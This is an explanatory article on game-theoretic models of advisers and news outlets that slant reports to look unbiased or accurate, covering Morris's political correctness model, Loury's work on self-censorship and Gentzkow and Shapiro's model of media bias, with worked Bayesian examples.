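# Pandering by advisers who want to appear unbiased

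## What does it mean to pander in order to look unbiased?

An adviser panders when she changes a report, against her own evidence, because of how her audience will judge her. The familiar case is a consultant who flatters a client by calling the client's plan excellent. Economists have also studied a less obvious case, in which an adviser is inclined to be honest and wants what her audience wants, but misreports so that nobody will mistakenly think she is biased. The problem can arise wherever people have to take a source's word, whether the source is a government expert, a stockbroker, a news outlet or an AI assistant.

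The standard example comes from the economist Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), which imagines a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action by race. She is not racist, but she has come to think that affirmative action is a poor way to deal with racism. The policy maker, who is not racist either and thinks that she probably isn't, would take that advice seriously and adjust his policy. But a racist would also advise against affirmative action. If she reports what she believes, the policy maker will think it somewhat more likely that she is racist, and if she minds that enough, she will recommend affirmative action even though she thinks it is bad policy. A policy maker who understands her position knows that she would recommend it whatever she had found, so he learns nothing from the recommendation, even when she means it.

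The argument applies to subjects other than race. Morris also mentions a public figure who liked the Clinton health plan without liking government intervention in general, and a Cold War analyst who wanted better relations with Cuba without being soft on communism. In each case, some people hold the opinion for good reasons and others because of a bias, and the listener cannot tell which is true of the speaker.

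### The parts of the problem

The adviser, or source, has information and reports it. The audience receives the report, acts on it and judges the adviser by it. The audience's prior is the probability it gives the claim before the report arrives. The adviser's signal is her private and usually imperfect evidence about the truth. In Morris's model, the claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and the signal is right more than half the time but not always. An honest adviser will therefore sometimes be wrong, so an error doesn't prove that she lied.

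The adviser's report is cheap talk, meaning that she gives up nothing by making it and cannot prove it. It therefore affects the outcome only through what the audience infers from it. Feedback means that the audience learns the truth after hearing the report.

In an equilibrium, neither the adviser nor the audience would gain by changing how she reports or how it interprets her reports while the other carries on as before. Cheap talk always allows a babbling equilibrium, in which the adviser in effect tosses a coin and the audience ignores her, so she has no reason to stop tossing coins. The interesting question is when a more informative equilibrium also exists.

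Tact and honest agreement can both look like pandering. Morris points out that speakers may choose softer words to avoid a bad impression while listeners translate them back into what the speaker meant, so no information is lost. Fryer (2024), in *The Economics of Political Correctness*, retells Morris's story with a professor who advises a politician on diversity programmes. He also had an AI system score the race- and sex-related papers in six top economics journals since 2006, and their conclusions leaned left by more than two to one. Fryer suspects that timid researchers or timid editors are the cause. He may be right, but the count alone can't show it, because researchers who honestly kept finding left-leaning results would produce the same tilt. To identify pandering, outsiders would have to compare what researchers report with the researchers' own evidence, which outsiders rarely see.

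### What one report does to a reputation

An adviser's reputation for being unbiased is how probable the audience thinks it is that she has no stake in a particular conclusion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much a single report should change her reputation.

Take some invented numbers. The audience is 80% sure that the social scientist is unbiased. An unbiased adviser reports her signal honestly and so, with the claim evenly balanced, comes out against affirmative action half the time. A biased adviser comes out against it every time. Then, once she has advised against:

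P(unbiased | advises against) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

Her one recommendation against has lowered the probability that she is unbiased from 80% to 67%. If she had recommended in favour, it would have risen to 100%, because we assume that biased advisers never do so.

An unbiased adviser can lose reputation even when everyone learns that her advice was right. Suppose that signals are correct three times in four and that affirmative action proves to be a mistake. Then 75% of unbiased advisers would have advised against it, and so would all the biased ones. The probability that she is unbiased is therefore 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, down from 80% before she gave her advice. (Had she been wrong, it would have dropped to 50%.) Her reputation falls because a biased adviser who always gives the same answer is certain to be right when the truth is on his side, while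 an honest adviser with imperfect evidence is sometimes wrong.

These figures assume that unbiased advisers stay honest and that biased ones always push the advice they favor. Either assumption may fail once advisers work out the same figures for themselves, and Morris's full model lets both kinds of adviser change their advice in response.

### Why an adviser with no vanity still cares

Morris argues that caring about good policy is enough to make a social scientist worry about looking biased. The social scientist in this argument has no pride to protect. She wants exactly what the policy maker wants, cares only about his current and later decisions, and expects to have useful knowledge about many of the later ones. If he comes to suspect her of bias, he will discount her future advice and make worse decisions.

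The same invented numbers show the size of the loss. Suppose a second evenly balanced question comes up, and a biased adviser would again push one side. An unbiased adviser no longer needs to protect her reputation, so she reports honestly. If an adviser with a spotless reputation reports in favor of that side, the audience's belief in it rises from 50% to 75%. If the adviser's reputation is two thirds, the same report raises it only to 62.5%. By telling the truth the first time, the unbiased adviser has lost half of her influence on that side of the question.

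The adviser must therefore weigh a worse decision today against being listened to more in the future. Morris recognizes that people also guard their reputations for other reasons. A political adviser may want office, a supervisor may want a raise, and an investment adviser may want a contract for another year. He focuses on the wish to be heard because it shows that an incentive to mislead can arise even when two people have the same goals and interact only by talking.

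### Biased, or badly informed?

An audience can also doubt how much an adviser knows, even if she has no stake in the answer. Her reputation for competence is the probability the audience assigns to her having accurate information, and it behaves differently from her reputation for being unbiased.

Morris (1997), a working-paper version of the same research, discusses the two together. The second kind of doubtful adviser tells the truth but is "stupid", by which Morris means that her signals are noisy. If a competent investment adviser passes on good news about a crazy-sounding scheme, her client has some reason to think less of her, because people with noisy signals hear such news more often than people with accurate ones do. A competent scientist who sees something surprising in her laboratory is in the same position, and may do better to build a reputation with conservative findings before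 she reports a radical one.

Suppose that one such scheme in twenty is good, that a competent adviser's signal is right nine times in ten, and that an incompetent adviser's signal is a coin toss. The competent adviser will then get a favourable signal about 14% of the time and the incompetent one 50% of the time, so a favourable report looks like a sign of incompetence. Feedback does not entirely remove the temptation to hide a favourable signal, because even after receiving one, the competent adviser gives the scheme only about a one-in-three chance of being good. She is more likely to be proved right if she warns the client off.

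A surprising report can thus damage an adviser's reputation for competence or for being unbiased, but the kind of surprise differs. The investment tip hurts her reputation for competence because the scheme seemed unlikely to succeed. Advice against affirmative action hurts her reputation for being unbiased, even when the audience thinks the question is evenly balanced, because biased advisers give the same advice. In Morris's 1997 results, a competent adviser whose audience fears she is honest but uninformed has a reputational reason to misreport only if her signal was very unlikely beforehand. An unbiased adviser whose audience fears she is informed but has a known bias always has a reputational reason to avoid the report that the bias would favour.

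The two cases also differ in how being proved right affects an adviser's reputation. The adviser who recommended the crazy scheme looks more competent than before if it pays off, but the social scientist looked more biased than before even though the advice proved right.

Real audiences often doubt both an adviser's impartiality and her competence. When a scientist on a chemical company's payroll reports an implausibly clean result for the company's product, readers may wonder whether the company's money has biased her or whether she has botched the experiment, and the two suspicions call for different remedies. The literature also separates them. The adviser in Morris's 2001 model wants to look unbiased, while the news outlet in Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 model wants to look accurate. Both slant their reports toward the audience's beliefs, but under different conditions.

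### Where the idea came from

Game theorists first studied the dishonest adviser. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. Only conduct can establish reliability, so a dishonest adviser benefits from supplying accurate and valuable information for a time, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting the trust this earns. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, applied the idea to politics, where an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to have better opportunities later. Spies who pass on information were among the cases they had in mind. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise this line of work by saying that the adviser usually builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys the trust.

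In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque put Sobel's adviser in a financial market and gave him imperfect signals. When a tip turns out to be false, investors cannot be sure whether he lied or made an honest mistake, so an opportunistic adviser can move prices repeatedly without investors ever fully finding him out.

Loury (1994), in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, analyzes public argument without a formal model. He uses "self-censorship" to mean the silence of people who share their community's values but disagree with it on some particular and fear ostracism if they say so. He assumes that the people most faithful to a community's values are generally the ones who most want to stay in good standing with it, and that the community is known to exclude those who speak offensively. A listener who knows nothing else about someone who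 speaks offensively anyway can therefore infer that the speaker is probably less faithful than average. Loyal members anticipate this inference and fall silent, so the disloyal make up more of those who still speak, and the inference becomes more accurate.

Loury gives an example of this process from the 1980s, when American students were demanding that universities sell their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. Some university presidents opposed apartheid but doubted that selling would help. Loury thinks it plausible that the presidents most committed to fighting racism also minded the students' disapproval most, and so gave in early. Those who kept resisting were increasingly people with little record of sympathy for progressive causes, until opposing the sale became an accurate sign of a lack of commitment to fighting racism. That made it even harder for progressives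 who doubted the policy to say so.

Announcing one's good intentions does not help, because it is more cheap talk, which a biased adviser can produce as easily as an unbiased one. Loury observes that "some of my best friends are..." now serves mainly to warn listeners of what is coming. He thinks it is reasonable for listeners to ask what type of person would say such a thing, even when they ought to be asking whether the argument is any good, because they might otherwise be manipulated.

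The argument depends most on its first premise, which does not always hold. Loury himself cites the economist Albert Hirschman's point that a member who risks punishment for the group's good may be showing great loyalty. If enough loyal members did this, offensive speech would no longer be evidence of disloyalty, and members would lose this reason to stay silent.

In the 1997 paper, Morris also objected that Loury does not explain where the norms about acceptable speech come from or examine the harm done by the censorship. In Morris's own model, the adviser has real information, so her silence leads to worse decisions, and the opinions that damage her reputation are the ones a biased adviser would voice more often. He took the repeated game from Sobel and from Bénabou and Laroque, but they had assumed that the honest adviser tells the truth, while he let her choose whether to do so.

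## Why would an honest adviser lie to avoid looking biased?

An adviser who shares her audience's aims and has only one question to answer has no reason to lie. In the main model of Morris's 2001 paper, the adviser therefore reports to the same audience on two unrelated decisions, and the audience learns whether her first report was right before it hears the second. Her only possible reason to lie in the first report is to influence what the audience will think of her when she gives the second.

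### The set-up

The best action in each decision depends on the state, a fact about the world that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The adviser receives a signal that matches the state with probability γ, which is between one half and one. She reports 0 or 1, the audience chooses an action, and then everyone learns the state. The second decision has a new state and a new signal, so only the audience's opinion of the adviser carries over from the first.

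The audience's loss is the squared distance between its action and the state, so its best action is the probability it gives to state 1. If it thinks state 1 is 65% likely, it chooses 0.65. Morris gives the two decisions weights x₁ and x₂ because they may differ in importance. A "good" adviser has the same losses and weights as the audience. A "bad" adviser wants the action to be as high as possible whatever the state, and puts her own weights, y₁ and y₂, on the two decisions. The adviser's initial reputation for being unbiased is λ, the probability the audience gives at the start to her being good.

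In one of Morris's examples, the action is how much an investor puts into a risky asset, and the bad adviser is trying to get rid of surplus stock of it. In another, a personnel officer divides a salary budget between a man and a woman on the advice of a supervisor, who may be sexist and want the man to get more regardless of his productivity. The bad adviser need not be selfish, though. According to an appendix, the same mathematics covers a dogmatist who wants exactly what the audience wants but was certain of state 1 before she saw any evidence.

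### Solving the last decision first

By the second decision the adviser has no reputation left to protect. The good adviser reports her signal and the bad one reports 1 regardless. (Babbling is possible here too, but if everyone expected it, nobody would care about reputation in the first place, so Morris sets it aside.) A report of 0 can then come only from a good adviser, and the audience takes it at face value. A report of 1 might come from either, so its effect depends on the reputation λ₂ that the adviser has by then:

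P(state 1 | report 1) = (1 − λ₂ + λ₂γ) / (2 − λ₂)

With γ = 0.75 and a reputation of 0.5, a report of 1 raises the audience's belief in state 1 from 50% to only 58%. The bad adviser therefore wants to enter the second decision with a high reputation, as the good adviser does, so that the audience will believe her report of 1 even when she has no evidence for it.

### The first decision

Suppose the good adviser tells the truth about the first decision as well. The bad adviser can't always do the same. If she always told the truth, the audience would learn nothing about her from a report of 1, so reporting 1 wouldn't hurt her reputation, and she would do it every time. By the same reasoning, she must report 1 more often than the good adviser does. In equilibrium, she always reports 1 after signal 1, and after signal 0 she falsely reports 1 with some positive probability ν.

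Bayes' rule then gives the adviser's new reputation in each case:

After report 0: λ / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ν)]

After report 1, if the state is 1: λγ / {λγ + (1 − λ)[γ + (1 − γ)ν]}

After report 1, if the state is 0: λ(1 − γ) / {λ(1 − γ) + (1 − λ)[1 − γ + γν]}

Suppose the adviser starts with a reputation of 0.5, γ is 0.75, and the bad adviser lies half the time after signal 0. A report of 0 raises the adviser's reputation to 0.67. A report of 1 lowers it to 0.29 if it proves wrong and to 0.46 if it proves right. As in the affirmative action example, being right reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. Although the bad adviser now sometimes reports honestly, she still reports 1 in 87.5% of cases when the state is 1, compared with 75% for a good adviser. Even an adviser who knew for certain that the state was 1 would improve her reputation by reporting 0.

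How often the bad adviser lies depends on how much she cares about the future. With these numbers, she does best to lie half the time if the second decision matters to her a little over five times as much as the first. If both matter equally to her, she always reports 1. Morris also works through a case in which the second decision matters ten times as much. In that case, she lies most when her reputation is very high or very low, because a single report would hardly change it. When her reputation is in between, she tells the truth more often to improve it.

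The good adviser faces a dilemma only after signal 1, because after signal 0 the truth is good for both the decision and her reputation. Reporting 1 puts the audience's belief in state 1 at 65%, close to the 75% that her evidence supports, while reporting 0 puts it at 25%. Under Morris's loss function, lying makes the first decision worse by 0.24 units, and the higher reputation it brings improves the second decision by only about 0.009 units. Lying is therefore worth it only if the second decision matters at least 26 times as much as the first. If the bad adviser always reports 1, the figure falls to about 12, because a single report of 0 then proves that an adviser is good.

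These thresholds are high, so an adviser who expects to be consulted on one more question of the same importance should tell the truth. But the second decision represents all the advice she hopes to give later, which may be a lot for someone starting a career in public policy.

Morris's Proposition 1 extends these findings to every informative equilibrium, including those in which the good adviser sometimes lies. The good adviser always reports 0 after signal 0, and at least sometimes reports 1 after signal 1. The bad adviser reports 1 more often than the good one. Reporting 0 raises the adviser's reputation and reporting 1 lowers it, whatever the truth turns out to be.

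The audience loses information but isn't systematically misled, because it knows how both kinds of adviser behave and discounts their reports accordingly. Its average action is still one half, just as it would be with no advice. An audience that took reports of 0 at face value could be systematically misled.

### Why a stronger wish to look good ends in babbling

In this model, the more good advisers want to stand out, the less clearly they do, because how the audience interprets each report depends on what good advisers do. Suppose that good advisers start reporting half of their 1s as 0s, while bad advisers don't change what they report.

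| | Good adviser always honest | Good adviser hides half her 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in state 1 after report 1 | 65% | 62.5% |
| Belief in state 1 after report 0 | 25% | 37.5% |
| Reputation after a correct report of 1 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Reputation after a wrong report of 1 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Reputation after a correct report of 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Reputation after a wrong report of 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

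Hiding a 1 now does about half as much harm, since the audience no longer takes a report of 0 very seriously. It also helps the adviser's reputation about twice as much, since so many of the remaining 1s come from bad advisers. A good adviser would now lie if the second decision mattered only about seven times as much as the first, so each lie makes the next more attractive.

The last row of the table shows that an adviser who wrongly reports 0 ends up with a better reputation than one who correctly reports it. This is because a bad adviser reports 0 only when she received signal 0, which is unusual when the state is 1. So when a report of 0 proves wrong, it most likely came from a good adviser who received signal 1 and hid it.

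Bad advisers also report 0 more often, because reporting 1 now moves the audience less and damages their reputation more. If the second decision isn't too important, reports may still carry some information. But Morris proves that they can't when the good adviser cares very little about the first decision compared with the second. In any informative equilibrium, she must sometimes report 1, and she would do that only if it barely hurt her reputation. That requires good and bad advisers to report almost identically. But then reporting 1 would barely hurt the bad adviser's reputation either, and it would still move the audience her way, so she would always report 1. The two kinds of adviser would then no longer report almost identically. This contradiction leaves babbling, in which reports carry no information, as the only equilibrium.

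By Proposition 2, if the first decision's weight is below some cutoff, the audience learns nothing from the first report in any equilibrium. Above a higher cutoff, there is an equilibrium in which the good adviser always tells the truth. Both cutoffs fall to zero as the audience's initial belief that the adviser is good approaches certainty, because with imperfect signals no single report can then damage her reputation much.

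Morris finds the proposition somewhat reassuring because concern for reputation is sure to silence advisers only where their silence does the least harm. In a footnote to the 1997 draft, he jokingly suggests that political correctness might be common in universities for the same reason that academic disputes are proverbially bitter, which is that so little is at stake.

This reassurance depends on why the adviser cares about her reputation. If she just wants to be useful later, she will sacrifice the present decision only to influence more important ones. But both propositions also hold for an adviser who cares about her salary or her chances of office. The value of those need not depend on how important the audience's decisions are, so she might stay silent about even the most important question the audience will ever face.

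### Is the audience better off not judging?

Fear for her reputation can make a good adviser lie, but judging her also helps the audience in two ways. Morris compares the model with one in which a new decision maker, who hasn't seen the first report or how it turned out, makes the second decision. Judging the adviser makes a bad one push her side less often, which Morris calls the discipline effect. It also helps the audience tell good advisers from bad ones before the second decision, which is the sorting effect. The political correctness effect, in which the good adviser hides what she knows, hurts the audience.

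In the running example, we can measure these effects as a percentage of the benefit the audience would get from an adviser whom everyone knew to be good. If the audience never updates its opinion of the adviser, a bad adviser always reports 1, and the audience gets 33% of that benefit on each decision. If the audience does update, and the good adviser stays honest while the bad one lies half the time, the audience gets 60% on the first decision and 35% on the second. Nearly all of the gain comes from discipline. If the first report is instead babbling, the audience gets nothing from it and still only 33% from the second, because a meaningless report can't help the audience sort advisers.

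The three effects together can therefore leave the audience better or worse off. In this example the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. The good adviser starts to lie only when the second decision is at least 26 times as important as the first, so an audience that loses all the advice on the first decision loses less than 4% of the total value of advice. The net effect would be worse for the audience if the adviser guarded her reputation for the sake of her career.

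Honest reporting may also make it harder for an audience to choose good advisers later, even though it improves the advice the audience gets now. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) studies an adviser who wants to look both skilled and unbiased. If she wants this enough, she may report truthfully, but the audience then learns only about her skill. When there is some misreporting, the audience also learns about her bias.

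### Which assumptions matter?

The result depends heavily on what kind of bad adviser the audience has in mind. In Morris's model, everyone knows which way a bad adviser would lean. Sobel, and later Bénabou and Laroque, assumed instead that the bad adviser was an enemy, who wants a low action when the state is 1 and a high one when it is 0. Wrong reports expose an enemy, whichever side they favour, so telling the truth never hurts a good adviser's reputation and she can always be honest. With only two possible reports, a good adviser can also stay honest if the audience is equally worried about bias in either direction.

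The 1997 draft adds a bad adviser who is biased and knows nothing. Morris finds that the good adviser may then have a reputational reason always to tell the truth. An ignorant adviser can be right only by luck, so a correct report counts in an adviser's favour if the ignorant one doesn't push her favoured side too often. The 2001 model is harder on good advisers because the bad adviser knows as much as they do and, when the truth is on her side, is right at least as often.

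The adviser's evidence must also be imperfect and impossible to prove. If it were always correct, the audience could treat any mistake as proof of bias, and an adviser of either kind who cared enough about the second decision would tell the truth. She would also tell the truth if she could show afterwards what her evidence had been. Morris therefore applies the model to "soft" information, such as an expert's overall judgement. However, Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that advisers may suppress even provable facts unless they commit in advance to disclosing them.

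In Morris's model, the audience has no evidence of its own until it learns the true state. Olszewski (2004), in *Informal communication*, gives the audience some evidence and studies an adviser who wants to look honest. If she wants this strongly enough, she reveals what she knows in the only equilibrium. The result doesn't overturn Morris's, because she cares about looking honest rather than unbiased, but it suggests that concern for reputation could encourage honesty if the audience were better informed.

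The audience also cannot pay the adviser for being right or commit in advance to how it will respond to her reports. Morris accepts that it would generally want to do one or the other if it could. The assumption suits public debate, where speaker and listener often have no other dealings, and Morris argues that it also fits many continuing relationships, such as between a journal editor and a referee. *Corruptible Advice* (Durbin and Iyer, 2009) adds a third party who secretly offers bribes to an adviser who wants to look incorruptible. The bribes may tempt a bad adviser to lie, but they can also persuade a good one to report favourable news that she would otherwise have held back for fear of looking bought.

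Finally, the adviser only gives advice, and the audience makes the decision. If she made the decision herself, a good adviser who cared enough about her reputation could prove she was good by choosing an action so low that no bad adviser would copy it, though the action might be a poor one. She can't prove this through advice, because the harm from a false report depends on how far the audience believes it, and the audience stops believing reports of 0 once good advisers make them too readily.

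### An adviser who values honesty for its own sake

The good adviser in the model wants good decisions but doesn't value honesty for its own sake, so she loses nothing by lying once the audience stops listening. Morris notes that if she also dislikes lying, she has a reason to report signal 1 even to an audience that won't believe her. Her loss from lying then no longer shrinks as lying becomes more common, and good advisers become more likely to stand out from bad ones.

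Whether real advisers are like this is an empirical question. In some of the studies in *Lying to appear honest*, lawyers and university students said they would underreport outcomes so favourable to them that the truth might look like a lie. These answers were hypothetical, but they fit an adviser who cares more about looking honest than being honest.

In *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2014) keep Morris's good and bad advisers and add one who always tells the truth. Little changes with two decisions, and the good adviser never falsely makes the suspect report, but she may do so when there are three decisions.

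Suppose the state is 0 and good advisers report 1 anyway. A bad adviser can also report 1, or he can report 0 and pass for an incorruptibly honest adviser. Honest advisers are the only ones the audience is sure to believe on the second decision, so bad advisers tend to report 0. A good adviser can then distinguish herself from them by reporting 1. The audience ignores her on the second decision but trusts her more on the third. Chen and Ishida prove that this can happen if honest advisers are common enough and the third decision is important enough, under the special assumption that the audience's possible gain from acting correctly in state 1 has no upper limit.

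They conclude that an offensive opinion isn't reliable evidence of honesty, since the speaker may be offending people for the sake of her reputation. They also show that giving offence for this reason can leave the audience better off, because the audience finds out sooner whom to trust. The result requires demanding conditions, so it is best read as a proof that such behaviour is possible. It also shows that Morris's firm prediction about which way the good adviser will lie depends on there being only two kinds of adviser, or only two decisions.

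### Away from the suspected bias

In Morris's model, the good adviser lies in the direction opposite to the bias that the audience suspects, rather than telling the audience what it already believes. The two states start out equally likely, so the audience has no prior opinion for the adviser to confirm, and it wants the truth. If the personnel officer feared that the supervisor was prejudiced against men, a fair supervisor would be tempted to overpraise the man, even though the officer's view of the two employees hadn't changed.

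The lie can even take the adviser past the audience's position. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, in *A Political Theory of Populism*, consider voters who fear that a politician is secretly right-wing or in the pocket of the rich. A moderate who wants to be re-elected chooses policies to the left of the median voter to show that he is neither. If he only wanted to agree with the median voter, he would have no reason to go further left. The more he values staying in office, the further left his policies move. Politicians choose policies instead of merely recommending them, so this is closer to the case in which the adviser makes the decision herself, and the signal works better than talk would.

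## Why do news outlets that want to be trusted repeat what their audience believes?

A news outlet that wants to look accurate shifts its reports toward what its audience believes, whereas Morris's adviser moves away from the bias her audience suspects, whatever that audience believes. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006) gives the example of a newspaper report that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor information or misjudged the evidence. Editors who expect that reaction will hesitate to print the story, even if they believe it.

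In this account, the outlet wants profit, the audience wants the truth, and neither has a political motive. The outlet's reputation is for accuracy, and the audience has no reason to suspect that the outlet favours one answer. Real readers may also suspect slant. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, a plain-language account of the research, they may attribute an unlikely report to some aim other than telling the truth. A reader who can't tell error from slant may say only that she no longer trusts the paper.

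### Why agreement looks like accuracy

In the simplest version, a single outlet serves an audience whose members all share the same prior. The truth is either L or R, and the audience initially believes it is R with probability θ ≥ 1/2. With probability λ the outlet is "high quality", which means it knows the truth and reports it. Otherwise it is "normal", which means it has a signal that is correct with probability π and can report whatever it likes. Here λ is the outlet's reputation for competence, whereas in Morris's model it was a reputation for being unbiased. The audience acts on the report and then learns the truth with probability μ. It then revises its opinion of the outlet, and the better that opinion, the higher the outlet's future profits.

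Suppose that θ is 0.7, π is 0.8 and λ is 0.5. From the audience's point of view, a high-quality outlet will report R 70% of the time, because that is how often R is true. A normal outlet that reports honestly will do so less often:

P(report R | normal, honest) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

A report of R is therefore slightly more typical of a high-quality outlet, and it raises the outlet's reputation from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.62), or 53%. A report of L lowers it to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.38), or 44%. The audience changes its opinion of the outlet without checking whether the report is true, because it already thinks R is probably true and so expects a source that makes mistakes to report L more often than a source that doesn't. A stronger prior makes the penalty larger. If θ were 0.75, a report of L would lower the outlet's reputation to 42%.

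This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning and doesn't require the audience to be prejudiced or vain. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that the same thing happens with many other kinds of evidence, as long as a good source's reports are always more informative than a poor one's.

Real outlets seldom print the opposite of what they know. After American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in 2003, Fox News reported that they had killed at least 54 Iraqis. The *New York Times* put the number at "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed it, while Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the local hospital were those of civilians. Gentzkow and Shapiro treat such choices of fact and wording as equivalent to reporting L or R, because the audience's judgement depends on the impression the report leaves.

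### How often the outlet misreports

Suppose first that the audience never learns the truth. A normal outlet with signal L would then do better to report R, if the audience expected it to be honest. But normal outlets can't all do this every time. If they never reported L, only high-quality outlets would, and a report of L would prove that an outlet was high quality. In equilibrium, normal outlets misreport just often enough for the two reports to be equally good for their reputations. This happens when they report R exactly as often as a high-quality outlet does. If σ is the share of L signals that they report as R, then

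[θπ + (1 − θ)(1 − π)] + σ[θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = θ

and so

σ = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

In the example, the outlet receives signal L 38% of the time and misreports 0.08 / 0.38, or 21%, of those signals as R. This raises its share of R reports by 8 percentage points, from the 62% it would have reported honestly to exactly 70%.

The share of misreported signals rises to 29% if the prior is 0.75, and falls to 12% if the prior stays at 0.7 but the signal is right nine times in ten. If the audience has no opinion (θ = 1/2), the outlet doesn't misreport at all. Morris's adviser, by contrast, could be tempted to lie on such a question. The formula doesn't depend on the outlet's original reputation, λ, so even a small chance that an outlet is high quality makes normal outlets imitate high-quality ones.

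The model has other equilibria when there is no feedback. In one of them, normal outlets ignore their signals and report R at random 70% of the time. The formula describes the most informative equilibrium. Gentzkow and Shapiro choose it because the model has only one equilibrium when there is any chance of feedback, and that equilibrium approaches the most informative one as the chance shrinks to zero.

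The audience knows that some reports of R are false, but it can't tell which. Someone who acts on an honest normal outlet's reports will be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignores the news and always bets on R. Misreporting lowers the 80% to 77.9%. This removes 21% of the news's value, the same as the share of contrary signals the outlet hides.

### What happens when the truth comes out

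When the audience learns whether a report was true, an outlet gains more from being accurate than from agreeing with the audience. High-quality outlets are never wrong in this model, so a proven mistake reduces an outlet's reputation to zero. Unlike in Morris's model, a correct report always improves the outlet's reputation, whichever side it favours. An outlet that is sure the audience will learn the truth therefore reports what its signal indicates, because it thinks that is most likely to be true.

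When feedback is possible but not certain, the outlet has to weigh both cases. Suppose it shares the audience's prior and its profits are proportional to its reputation. After signal L, it still thinks there is a 37% chance that R is true. If the audience expects honesty and never learns the truth, reporting R instead of L improves the outlet's reputation by about 9 percentage points. If the audience does learn the truth, reporting R lowers the outlet's expected reputation by about 15 points. Honesty is therefore better once the chance of feedback reaches about 38%. At a 20% chance, the outlet still misreports L signals, but only about 11% of them.

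In Gentzkow and Shapiro's general result (Proposition 1), the outlet always reports R signals truthfully and misreports L signals with some probability less than one. That probability rises with the audience's prior belief in R and falls with feedback, reaching zero before feedback is certain. It also approaches zero as the normal outlet's signal becomes perfect. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in forecasts of the weather, sports results or stock returns, and more in coverage of foreign wars, tax policy or the science of global warming, where the truth emerges late or not at all.

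Two assumptions make feedback so effective. The first is that the best outlets never make mistakes. If they sometimes did, a proven error would damage an outlet's reputation less, and keeping normal outlets honest would probably take more feedback. The second is that an outlet's signal is strong enough to change what the outlet itself believes. Morris's investment adviser had a weaker signal, since she still doubted the crazy-sounding scheme after getting good news about it.

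### Why the outlet can't just promise to be honest

Slant makes the product worse, and readers would pay more for an outlet they knew to be honest. But they pay before they read, so the price depends on how honest they expect the outlet to be. Once readers expect honesty, an outlet with an L signal can improve its reputation by reporting R. The outlet would like to commit to honest reporting but has no way to do so.

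Gentzkow and Shapiro prove (Proposition 2) that when high-quality outlets are rare, a rule forcing the outlet to report its signal truthfully could make it strictly better off and its audience no worse off. They need this condition because honest reports would also help the audience identify normal outlets, which would reduce those outlets' future profits. If hardly any outlets are high quality, no report changes the audience's opinion by much, and the gain from better news outweighs that loss.

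Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) point out in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, a survey of the theory, that a rational audience that wants information should not normally receive distorted news, because distortion only makes the news less useful. They name reputation as the exception. Concern for their reputation can lead outlets that cannot commit to the truth to distort the news.

But even a rational audience may want a different kind of slant. An outlet that has to reduce a lot of evidence to a single recommendation must decide how much evidence is enough. A reader who leans toward R may sensibly choose an outlet that recommends L only when the case for it is strong, since she would have weighed the evidence the same way. This isn't pandering, but an outsider who saw only the outlet's recommendations would have trouble telling the difference.

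### Rivals as a source of feedback

Audiences often find out that one outlet was wrong by reading another. To study this, Gentzkow and Shapiro let one outlet break a story while its rivals learn the truth and publish follow-ups. Each member of the audience may read one of the follow-ups or none, and the more rivals there are, the more likely she is to find one that she wants to read. If μ̃ is the chance that the truth comes out in some other way and φ(J) is the chance that she reads a follow-up when there are J outlets, her total chance of feedback is

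μ̄ = μ̃ + (1 − μ̃)φ(J)

Suppose that in the running example the truth comes out in other ways one time in ten. The first outlet will stop misreporting once about 31% of the audience reads a follow-up. With enough independent rivals, slant disappears.

The rivals tell the truth to protect their reputations. They know the facts for certain, so they have no reason to misreport, just like a normal outlet with a perfect signal. This assumption is generous, because a rival with an imperfect signal would also be tempted to side with the audience, and its follow-up might then confirm the first outlet's error. Gentzkow and Shapiro later acknowledge, in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (2008), that extra competitors add little information if they all use the same sources or reprint the same wire stories.

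Rivals may also want to damage the first outlet. This could make them less truthful if nobody can verify what they say, because they would gain by contradicting a correct report. But the same motive helps when they can prove their claims and doing so costs money. An outlet that cared only about its own reputation might not bother to investigate, whereas one that hoped to embarrass a competitor would pay to expose a mistake, though not to confirm a correct report.

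Joint ownership can remove this check. Suppose one company owns all the outlets, and they are either all high quality or all normal. If one outlet contradicted another, the audience would know the company was normal, because high-quality outlets never disagree. So every follow-up confirms the original story, whether or not it is true, and the audience learns nothing from it. Slant is therefore the same however many outlets the company owns. This result depends on the outlets sharing a reputation. If the audience judged each one separately, the owner might be willing to sacrifice one outlet's reputation for another's.

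Shapiro gave the example of CBS News, whose anchor Dan Rather reported in 2004 that President Bush's family had used its influence to get him into the Texas Air National Guard. The documents behind the story may have been forged, and both Rather and the head of CBS News apologised. "If everything was owned by CBS, we might not have seen this response," Shapiro told Chicago Booth.

### When the audience disagrees with itself

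So far everyone in the audience has had the same prior. Gentzkow and Shapiro also consider two outlets and two equally large groups of readers. One group thinks R is true with probability θ, and the other thinks L is true with probability θ. Each reader chooses the outlet she expects to be more useful.

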